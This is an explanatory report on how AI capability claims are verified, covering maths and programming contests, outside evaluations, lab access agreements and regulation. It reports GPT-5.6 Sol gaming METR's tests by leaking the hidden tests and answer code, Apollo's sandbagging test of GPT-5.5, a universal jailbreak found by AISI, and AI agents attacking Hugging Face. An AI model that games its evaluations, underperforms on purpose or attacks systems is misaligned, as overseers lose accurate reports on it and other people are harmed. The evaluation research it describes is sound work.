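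OpenAI's Alexander Wei posted his company's IMO result on Saturday 19 July, right after the closing ceremony. Google announced its result on Monday. Demis Hassabis said his lab had respected the IMO Board's original request to wait until experts had verified the results and the students had received their recognition. OpenAI said it had permission to publish on Saturday.

The Sizzle wrote that OpenAI had reportedly declined to take part in the official process. According to Brown, the IMO had emailed about two months earlier to offer a version of the contest in Lean, and OpenAI turned it down because it was working on reasoning in natural language. He said nobody ever offered a natural-language version. Both accounts can be true if The Sizzle was referring to the Lean offer.

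The two-day gap came from decisions about publicity and, as with the ETH proofs, does not show which lab was ahead. In *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, Willison repeated a rumour that Google's team was waiting for its public relations department, then corrected it.

### Why the two scores matched

Two rival systems solved exactly the same five problems, and the exam's uneven difficulty is a simpler explanation for this than similar abilities or learning from the same source. vEnhance called problems 1 to 5 "surprisingly accessible" and problem 6 "brutal", and 45 students also finished on exactly 35 points.

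Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that five of the six problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any they had solved. Such an exam cannot distinguish a system barely able to solve the first five from one nearly able to solve the sixth.

Tests of public models partly support Epoch AI. MathArena, which tests models on new competition problems, found that problem 3 was the only one that any public model solved consistently. But Huang and Yang, in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, claimed a gold-level result with public models by having each model repeatedly check and repair its own proofs. The models apparently had the ability but needed careful elicitation to show it. One of the three models, GPT-5, came out in August 2025, after the contest, so only the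 results from the two older models are free of the suspicion that the model had seen the answers.

### Perfect scores in 2026

Students sat the 2026 papers in Shanghai on 15 and 16 July. Seven of the 666 contestants got full marks, a much bigger achievement than a score of 35 had been in 2025. The British team's results show that the difficulty was in problems 3 and 6. One student solved every problem, while the other five, including one who won gold, scored 0 or 1 on each of those two.

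On 22 July two Chinese companies announced scores of 42 out of 42 at the maths Olympiad. Huawei had entered its Celia system, and Xiaohongshu, the company behind the social media app RedNote, had entered dots-note-3.0. Press reports disagreed about which company was first. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, credited Xiaohongshu, while the AFP report in The Straits Times, *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026), treated the two as joint firsts.

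The rules seem to have been stricter than in 2025. According to AFP, companies received the problems only after the students had taken the exam, and the companies had to submit their answers within a set time. Xiaohongshu said that the test prohibited human intervention and that the organisers marked the answers.

However, most of this information comes from the companies. AFP took the students' scores from the official scoreboard but quoted no organiser on the AI entries, and it had no statement like the one Dolinar made about Google in 2025. The companies are probably telling the truth about who marked their answers, since the organisers could easily have contradicted them. But the ban on human help is reliable only if someone monitored it, and the coverage doesn't mention any monitoring. Until the organisers publish the AI scores and the conditions, the two perfect scores are self-reported,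 though the claim that they were officially marked is plausible.

In the same week, Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, said he had given the problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and that all four had also achieved a perfect score of 42. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) pointed out that much of the press treated all six results as equivalent, although agents based on Claude had marked Das's four. The Anthropic model's answers were therefore marked by agents based on a closely related model.

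The best support for these claims came from people who reran the test. Cline, which makes a tool for AI agents, gave eight models the six problems and had markers grade the proofs without knowing which model wrote them. It also published step-by-step records of each run. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* reports that the cheap open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30, one point above the gold boundary, for 12 cents. Cline put this at about 1/140 of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which works out at about $17 for that model. If a model can win gold for 12 cents, it is much easier to believe that a well-funded lab scored 42. But this is evidence about the field in general, and testing other models doesn't confirm the results for Celia or dots-note-3.0.

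### The 2025 programming contest

The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) leaves little to a marker's judgement, because a computer runs each submitted program on hidden test cases and accepts or rejects it. On 17 September 2025, Google announced a gold-medal result at that year's World Finals (Lin and Cheng, 2025, *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*). OpenAI announced on the same day that its models had solved all 12 problems, two more than Google's.

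*Gemini achieved gold-medal performance at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Breuer, 2025) reports that Google's system solved Problem C, an optimisation task that no university team solved. That is stronger evidence of a frontier capability than a score that 45 teenagers matched. However, each university team had three students sharing one computer, and the labs' hardware had no comparable limit. OpenAI's 12 solutions came from two models, GPT-5 and an experimental one, so that total doesn't measure the ability of either model alone. The public could use only a lightweight version of Google's system.

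### What different demonstrations prove

An edited video is weak evidence of what a model can do. In December 2023 Google released one in which its Gemini model seemed to watch a person's hands and chat about them in real time. When the person made the gestures for rock, paper and scissors one after another, the model named the game. Google's developer blog showed that in the actual test the model had received still photographs of all three gestures together, plus a written question with a hint that this was a game. Google had also cut the delays and shortened the answers in the video.

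The model did recognise the game, but the video appeared to show it following live events without being told what to look for, which was a different ability from the one Google had tested. An editor can also pick the best of 50 takes, cut out a person who is helping, and hide how long the machine took. A live demonstration on the company's own stage removes the editing, but the company still chooses the task and can rehearse it until it works.

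Labs cannot choose the tasks in contests run by others, such as the IMO and ICPC. How much more these results prove depends on the rules. First Proof, a challenge that 11 mathematicians set on 5 February 2026, gave AI systems a week to solve ten research problems. When the results came out, Scientific American reported that it was too soon to conclude how many problems the systems had solved without human help, because a week is plenty of time for a person to steer a model. Companies' internal efforts had also been opaque. In a second, official round, the best model got six or seven of the ten problems basically right, according to Scientific American. Nature reported that ten researchers had each supplied a question that they had solved in their own work and that had never appeared in print or online.

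The organisers of the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, seem to have learned a similar lesson. Committee minutes from IOI (2026) record a plan to discuss an AI competition run "in a more proper and formal way than in 2025".

Companies can also choose which contest attempts to make public, and better rules for each entry would not solve this. A student's zero on a problem is published, as the coordinator in *A brief perspective* noted, but a company whose model does badly in a private test can keep quiet. The remedy is for companies to register before the exam and for the organisers to publish every score.

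Published outputs are stronger evidence because readers don't have to trust the marker. Like the ETH proofs, though, they don't show how many attempts failed, how much computing the lab used or how much people helped. At the time of the discussion under *A brief perspective*, neither lab had posted the prompts it used in 2025, and one commenter observed that a small addition to a prompt could make a problem much easier. For example, including the number 6 in the prompt for problem 4 would have given away part of the answer.

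Public release is the strongest of these demonstrations because anyone can repeat the test or try new problems. Testers see the prompt and the bill, so the lab can't secretly help the model or spend a large sum on a single answer. They can also run the model 100 times and publish the success rate, so it doesn't matter which attempts the lab chose to show.

But outsiders can also mislead. Cline sells a product that runs these models, and its headline depends on a single run that cleared the gold boundary by one point. A second run might well have produced a silver. Anyone repeating an old contest must also make sure that the model didn't train on the solutions and can't look them up, which gets harder every month after the exam. And the released model may be weaker than the one the lab announced, as with Deep Think, so a failure by the public version is only weak evidence against the original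 claim, while a success makes the claim much more believable.

### Two results in one week

By the end of July 2025, it was safe to say that OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had a system that could produce correct proofs of five new olympiad problems. The proofs were public, and the official marking of Google's answers supported its result. Hardly anyone seriously disputed that part of the joint claim.

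The results were much weaker evidence of how reliable the systems were. A system that solves 80% of problems like the first five has about a one in three chance of solving all five. If ten labs had tested systems of that quality, about three would have scored 35 points, and the rest would have had little reason to announce their results. Outsiders would have seen three systems that solved all five problems, though each fails on one in five problems like them. The number of labs that tried in 2025 is unknown, so nobody can work out how much selective reporting there was.

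The contest may also have made the labs' timing look closer than it was. They reported their results in the same week because the exam took place that month. One of them might have had the capability since the spring and the other only since early July. A contest score shows only that a lab had the capability by the date of the exam. Establishing when each lab first had it would require internal test records, which neither has published.

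## What outside evaluators can check and who can require it

Contest markers see only a model's answers, while a third-party evaluator can run the model, count its failures, change the test conditions and look for cheating. But the lab still decides what the evaluator may use and for how long, and often has a say in what it may publish. Evaluations of two OpenAI models from 2026, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, are good examples because the published accounts describe the test conditions as well as the scores.

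### An evaluation from start to finish

An evaluation begins with an agreement about access. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a standard non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI gave it the final version of the model, a second version that METR calls "railfree", the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers), a guide to setting up OpenAI's harness, and answers to a risk questionnaire.

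The agreement between the lab and the evaluator determines which questions the evaluator can answer. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time. An evaluator with only a few days may be unable to build a better harness after the first one fails, yet the lab could still truthfully announce that outsiders had tested its model.

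Next, the lab gives evaluators a copy of the model saved during training, called a checkpoint, which may differ from the version it later releases. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview before its release and later received a newer checkpoint. According to the institute, the newer checkpoint did better on cyber tasks and was the first to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks. Anyone who had compared the older checkpoint with a rival's finished model could have ranked the two labs wrongly.

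Evaluators have known for years that limited access to a model makes its capabilities hard to judge. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an early assessment of GPT-4 by ARC, the organisation that METR grew out of. In it, ARC said it could not reliably judge the model's risky capabilities until it had tested the final version and done its own fine-tuning (extra training).

A lab can also change its product after the test. According to the system card OpenAI published with GPT-5.5, AISI spent six hours finding a universal jailbreak, a method that got past the model's safeguards on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the version it gave AISI had a configuration problem, so AISI could not verify that the final setup worked. OpenAI also reports in the card that the final setup blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak from its other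 outside testing campaigns.

Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. That is slightly too strong, since the other campaigns used outside testers, but the public saw their results only through OpenAI's summary. The safeguards were the only part AISI could not verify, so its measurements of what GPT-5.5 could do are unaffected.

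Once evaluators have access to a model, eliciting its full ability costs money. AISI let GPT-5.5 use up to 50 million tokens per attempt on short cyber tasks and up to 100 million on simulated attacks. Performance was still improving at both limits, so the scores are minimum estimates of the model's ability, and a larger budget would probably produce higher ones.

A model's refusals can also hide what it can do. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) received a version of GPT-5.5 that refused fewer cyber requests, and its testers switched to that version whenever the launch version refused.

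The number of attempts can change a score as much as the choice of model. On AISI's expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 66.7% with one attempt at each task and 90.5% when one success in five attempts was enough. GPT-5.4 scored 52.4% and 71.4% under the same conditions. If one lab reported a five-attempt score for GPT-5.4 and another reported a one-attempt score for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 would seem to be the better model.

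The sample was also small. The five-attempt scores and their margins of error are consistent with a set of 21 tasks, of which GPT-5.5 would have solved 19 and GPT-5.4 would have solved 15. GPT-5.5's score had a margin of error of almost 13 percentage points either way, and AISI judged that the model's overall lead on these tasks was within the margin of error.

### Three scores from the same runs

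After the runs finish, the evaluator still has to decide what counts as a success. METR wanted to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. It used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that METR would use to mark its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored such runs:

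| How METR scored the cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | far outside the range METR considers reliable |

Every rule for scoring runs in which the model cheats has a flaw. Counting them as failures gives the model no credit for tasks it could have solved honestly, while counting them as successes gives it credit for tasks it avoided doing. Excluding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks it most needed data on.

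If a rival lab's model never cheated and had a time horizon of 40 hours, it would be far ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol under METR's standard rule and behind it under the other two. Two labs could therefore use the same test and the same runs to announce either that they had reached the same capability or that one had overtaken the other.

METR did not consider any of its three numbers robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared. The conclusion is plausible, but it relies partly on self-reported results, so it is weaker than an ordinary outside check.

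METR noted that the wording of a task may also affect how often a model cheats, so a second evaluator with different instructions could get a different result from the same model. The best protection is to fix the scoring rule before the test and also publish the results under alternative rules. METR already had a standard rule and published all three estimates.

### The lab's review of the text

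OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's post before publication. METR says that, by an informal understanding, they were checking only for confidential information, not judging its conclusions. The review led to no changes in METR's conclusions or tone, and METR was free to publish anything that depended only on public information.

OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". Nothing suggests that OpenAI abused this right, but readers cannot see conclusions that a lab has blocked.

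### What each level of access can settle

An evaluator's access can range from the public product to a desk inside the lab:

| Access | What an evaluator can establish | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How often the released model succeeds on a given test | Abilities that the safeguards block, and whether the model trained on the test |
| Pre-release version | The same, before launch | Whether the lab releases that version |
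| Safeguards off and reasoning visible | Whether refusals hid an ability, and whether the model cheated or suspected a test | Whether more elicitation would help, and what was in the training data |
| Staff inside the lab | Training records, failed runs, dates and the amount of human help | Whatever the lab puts off limits or keeps out of the published report |

Public access is enough to check an ordinary benchmark score. Epoch AI did this for several models on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. For each model, it subtracted its own score from the published one and divided the gap by its standard error, a measure of how far chance typically moves a score. For GPT-5, the gap was 1.2 points and the standard error 2.2, a ratio of about 0.5. A ratio of about 2 would have counted as a significant difference, and the largest in the study was only 1.

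This test would miss small exaggerations. With standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points, a lab could have inflated its score by about 4 to 6 points before Epoch's method flagged it. Seven of the eight published scores came from the developers, and six of those seven were higher than Epoch's, though the average gap across the seven was about 1 point. Chance alone would put at least six of the seven higher about one time in 16. The developers' scores may be slightly optimistic, but far too little to explain a 10-point lead.

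Ruling out a capability is much harder than confirming one. A model that fails a test may lack the ability, or it may have refused, run out of budget or deliberately scored badly, which is called sandbagging. Evaluators have a better chance of spotting sandbagging if they can read the model's reasoning.

Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether AI systems deceive people, tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. In one test, the model had an incentive to score below 50% but scored 99.6%. In 52% of those samples, its written reasoning showed at least a moderate suspicion that it was being tested, and in some it identified the test as one for sandbagging. An evaluator who saw only the score would not have known this, and it leaves open whether the model would behave the same way when it suspected nothing.

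Staff inside a lab could check things that no test can, such as whether the logs show failed attempts, what the original prompts were and who had helped the model. Nobody outside can establish these facts about the two ETH proofs. Staff with access to the training data could also search it for benchmark questions, which would catch the kind of leak that Epoch's comparison could not.

### Evaluators' ties to the labs

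A dispute in January 2025 showed how an evaluator's ties to a lab can undermine a result. Epoch AI curates FrontierMath, a set of difficult, unpublished mathematics problems. In December 2024 OpenAI said that its o3 model had scored just over 25% on it, while other models scored less than 2%. Meyer (2025) reported in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and that its contract prevented Epoch from disclosing this until the day of the o3 announcement. A contractor complained that mathematicians who had contributed problems had not known about the link.

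OpenAI also had access to a large share of the problems and their solutions. Epoch apologised for the secrecy and said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material and had never seen a separate set of problems that Epoch held back. The held-back set is much better protection because outsiders can compare a model's score on it with its score on the other problems, whereas nobody outside OpenAI could check whether the company had kept its verbal promise.

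In April 2025 Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released to the public, and it scored about 10%. The gap between this score and the 25% from OpenAI's demonstration does not prove that OpenAI had trained on the problems, because the released model differed from the one in the demonstration, OpenAI may have used more computing power and a better harness, and Epoch ran a newer edition of the problem set. But 25% was a poor description of the released product, and a rival that matched that score in April would have matched a model the public could not use.

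Evaluators can depend on labs for more than money. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* reports that labs gave METR non-public access and computing credits under informal arrangements. An evaluator that needs a lab's goodwill for its next project has a reason to soften its current report, even if nobody asks it to. A lab that dislikes a report can also choose another evaluator next time.

The newer arrangements vary a lot in how financially independent the evaluators are. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for evaluation work. The two companies already run a joint business group. An open letter from a group of evaluators argues that evaluators inside a lab should have no other significant commercial business with it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce,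 a nonprofit research lab, is taking no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI will cover the computing costs.

### Evaluators inside the labs

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and the details alarmed the field. In September, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman promised that evaluators at OpenAI would have "employee-like access".

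Anthropic's programme came first. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started to get this kind of access. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture.

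Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or its practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators have less freedom to publish. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs approval to publish.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks from early December. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access.

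Critics focused on whom the assessors could talk to. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

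Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had fired, called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly. He may hold a grudge, but he knows how such access works because he had been OpenAI's technical contact for two evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme and the choice of assessors but agreed that the programme fell short of the pledge.

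Transluce will have access to at least one model otherwise available only to OpenAI staff, but it is not allowed to publish results about such models. This would seriously limit any attempt to confirm a capability claim, because labs often make their most impressive claims about internal systems. Transluce could learn that a claim was false and be unable to say so publicly. Its full report would go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

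Apollo's team cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines, Apollo has the right to say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. This is useful because readers can give a lab's other statements less weight when they know it refused to confirm something. But the information itself, such as an employee's remark that a model had failed 40 times before it succeeded, might never be published.

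None of this work is meant to check capability claims. The assessors at OpenAI are examining whether models could work against their developers and whether the company's safeguards and tests would catch them. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. If OpenAI and Anthropic announced the same mathematical result, METR would have staff working with both companies, but its agreement with OpenAI does not include checking the announcement.

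### Why labs limit access

Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of its computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to show the information to evaluators and let them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. According to CNA, Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets, though Anthropic became more open during the talks.

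Maintaining evaluators' access also takes work. A comment under *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* describes how hard it was to keep a model running for METR while Anthropic was rebuilding its systems and the contacts at both organisations kept changing. The commenter proposed that once ten people at a lab can use a model, at least one person at METR should be able to use it too.

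These are good reasons to protect technical details, and METR itself called it "very reasonable" for labs to check reports for accidental leaks. They are much weaker reasons to control an evaluator's conclusions, since a statement like "the model solved 12 of 100 problems" doesn't reveal how the model was trained.

Computing cost is the difficult case because labs treat it as secret, but a capability claim is incomplete without it. An evaluator could confirm a range, such as "under $10,000 for each attempt", without publishing the exact figure.

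Another compromise is for evaluators to use non-public evidence and mark each place where their conclusions depend on it, so readers can see which conclusions they have to take on trust. METR tried to do this in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which it carried out at Anthropic earlier in 2026. METR drew on a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and a version of Anthropic's February risk report that included five passages left out of the public version.

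### Who can require a check

If two labs announced that their models could each do a month of research without help, and neither allowed outside testing of the claim, hardly anyone could force them to.

The signatories of the White House accord of September 2026 agreed to have independent outside auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, as Tom's Guide noted, and it concerns safety practices, so a lab could fully honour it and still exaggerate what its models can do. OpenAI describes its commitment as "independent assessments of our safety controls", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and presents its November programme as part of meeting it.

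American state laws and bills have also focused on safety. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of frontier models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. That could cover a lab that falsely denied its model could help build a biological weapon, but it would not cover one that overstated its model's skill at mathematics.

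Two other California proposals, both from 2025, dealt with outside evaluators. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models for risk of harm. Certification would have been optional, but a developer whose certified model caused harm could have used the certificate in its defence. AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors and rules for their conduct. This could have made outside checks more trustworthy, but no lab would have been obliged to have one. Neither bill, in these versions, would have let anyone demand a test of a benchmark score.

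Illinois lawmakers considered a more direct approach, a bill (HB 4705 in the House and SB 3261 in the Senate) that would have auditors verify whether companies comply with their own safety policies. Transformer reported in April 2026 that AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, had endorsed the bill. If a lab's policy promises to test for cyberattack skills, an auditor could find that the lab had skipped the test, but would not necessarily check whether it had reported the right score.

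The European Commission has the strongest powers. Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose AI model, appoint independent experts to help, and demand access to the model, including its source code. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect in August 2026.

The European Commission's power to evaluate general-purpose models under Article 92 of the EU AI Act covers their capabilities, because the Act's strictest rules for these models depend on how capable they are. But the Commission can use Article 92 only to check whether a company complies with the Act, when the documents it has supplied aren't enough, or to investigate systemic risks, which are large-scale dangers such as major cyberattacks. A joint claim that two models can break into well-defended networks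 could justify an evaluation, but one about a theorem almost certainly would not. The Act also generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, which leaves out many of the internal systems behind recent announcements.

The Act also does not settle how much access an ordinary outside evaluator should get. The EU's code of practice for these models calls for "appropriate" access, but Charnock and colleagues point out that it does not specify what that means in practice. A lab could argue that a week with the public interface is appropriate even if an evaluator wants three months with the safeguards off.

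Courts and consumer regulators can also obtain evidence. In November California sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents, including the Hugging Face attack. Lawsuits like this can force a company to hand over internal records. The US Federal Trade Commission, which has opened an inquiry into the AI labs, can demand documents and act against deceptive advertising. It might pursue an exaggerated claim about a product on sale, but it is much less likely to pursue a research announcement about a model that nobody can buy.

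For now, the people who publish or use the results have more influence over capability claims than governments do. Benchmark owners can refuse to list scores they have not measured, as ARC Prize does for its verified results. Journals can ask for the prompts and the number of failed attempts, and a large customer can insist on running its own test before signing a contract. None of them can force a lab to open its systems, but they can make an unchecked claim less useful to the lab.

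## Claims about systems that stay inside the lab

In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced eleven days apart that AI was doing a sizeable part of their own AI research, and the two posts were easy to read as a joint claim. Both concern systems used inside the companies, so outsiders had no released model to rerun and no test answers to score. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had already pointed out that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside the labs.

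### The intern and the 26%

OpenAI announced on 6 September, in *Research acceleration* (2026), that it had met Altman's goal of an automated research intern. It defined an intern as a system that handles clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take an experienced researcher several days. People still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. The definition doesn't include a success rate, a budget or a limit on human help.

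Most of OpenAI's supporting figures describe how much its staff use agents. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth of users more than $7,000. Agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, but before June they had run for less time than people worked. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* pointed out that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI gives agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless approach adds a full workday to the total.

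One analysis did look at whether the agents succeeded. OpenAI used an AI system, an "agentic classifier", to judge the tasks that researchers had set, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful tasks in the 4-to-8-hour group had needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI's definition of an intern extends to longer tasks that take a few days.

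Anthropic published its figures on 17 September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Its R&D Automation Index rates the company's research work on a scale developed by Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the levels. At AL0, AI plays no part. At AL3, it collaborates, doing large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt under human supervision. At AL5, it works with no person involved.

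In August, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work, up from under 1% in February. It did more than 90% at AL3 or above and none at AL5. Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal documents and used its own models to do the rating. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method.

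### Why nobody can compare the two figures

Anthropic's and OpenAI's posts look more alike than they are because both borrow from Epoch AI. Anthropic used Epoch's scale of how much AI does, while OpenAI sorted its agents' output using Epoch's list of the phases of research, which runs from deciding what to work on to communicating the results.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What the headline describes | What a system can do | How a company divides its work |
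| Records used | Agent sessions and usage | Slack and other internal documents |
| Who rated the work | An AI classifier | Anthropic's own models |
| Human role | Direction, with interventions | Supervision after a high-level prompt |

The same model could lead very different shares of the research work at two companies. Suppose it can lead 40% of coding tasks and nothing else. It would lead 26% of the research work at a company where coding is 65% of that work, but only 10% at a company where coding is 25%. An outsider who knew only the 26% and 10% figures would wrongly conclude that the first company had a much better model.

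The unit of work matters just as much. If agents lead ten one-hour tasks while a person leads one 30-hour task, the agents have led 91% of the tasks but only 25% of the hours. The jump from under 1% to 26% may also partly reflect where the scale's thresholds fall. A model that needed slightly too much direction in February to count as leading could reach AL4 on many kinds of task at once after a modest improvement.

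OpenAI's result is no easier to translate into Anthropic's terms, because the phrase "1 or more interventions" covers tasks that a rater might put at different levels. For example, a rater might put a successful task with one short correction at AL4, and a task in which the researcher rewrote the plan twice at AL3.

### How much faster the research goes

Research should speed up if AI does a growing share of it, and several people have tried to measure by how much. Anthropic's 26% alone would imply that the work goes only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74), assuming Claude did that share without taking up any human time and everything else took as long as before. Help with the remaining 74% would add to that.

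In its August risk report, Anthropic judged that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* adds that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

METR then made an outside check, separate from the programme that places evaluators inside Anthropic, with access to internal data and staff from 12 August to 29 October. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the pace was 1.9 times the earlier one on the index of benchmarks that Anthropic uses, with a 95%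 confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and METR's wider judgement allowed for a range of 1.3 to 3.

These numbers fit Anthropic's August statement better than they appear to. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with much uncertainty. If that means 80% of the extra 0.9, AI accounts for 0.72, and Anthropic would be moving at about 1.18 times its old pace without AI. AI would then have multiplied its speed by 1.9/1.18, or about 1.6, which is less than double. However, METR had seen a private version of the August report and judged that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

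METR acknowledged that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it measures tasks whose results are easy to verify, and that growth in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. According to Zvi, METR's team hadn't expected much acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased them toward finding it.

Other measures of the same company give much larger numbers. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred that coding agents alone had made researchers more than twice as productive, assuming that a line of code was worth as much as before. Others at METR disagree, and he notes that Claude checked his mathematics but no other person did.

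The inference depends heavily on how much of research is coding. One textbook model multiplies the amount of code, raised to the power of coding's share of the work, by a similar term for everything else. With a share of one third, eight times the code doubles the output ($8^{1/3} = 2$). With a share of one fifth, output rises by only about half. If agents write twice as many lines to do the same job, the eightfold increase in code is only a fourfold increase in work done, and with a share of one third, output rises by a factor of about 1.6 instead of 2.

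The highest figure came from informal Slack polls, in which employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered this very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and one person's gain doesn't speed up a whole company equally. For example, an engineer who writes code 12 times as fast may spend the saved hours waiting for a training run. In May, METR (2026) had already judged that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about the level of risk, citing its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions.

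Outside the labs, Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on open-ended research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the research questions of two unpublished papers and did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions ended much the same way. Two cases are very few, and authors may be hard on answers that differ from their own. But the result is compatible with OpenAI's claim as OpenAI defined it, because an intern gets well-defined tasks and someone else decides whether the result is worth having.

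### What an outsider would need to see

The most useful records are the task logs, which contain the prompts, what the agent did, each human intervention and the result. An outsider could have people rate a random sample of a few hundred tasks without knowing what the AI rater had decided, and the disagreements would show how far to trust the headline figure. If they agreed with only 70% of the "leads" ratings at Anthropic, the 26% would fall to about 18%, plus any "leads" tasks the AI rater had missed.

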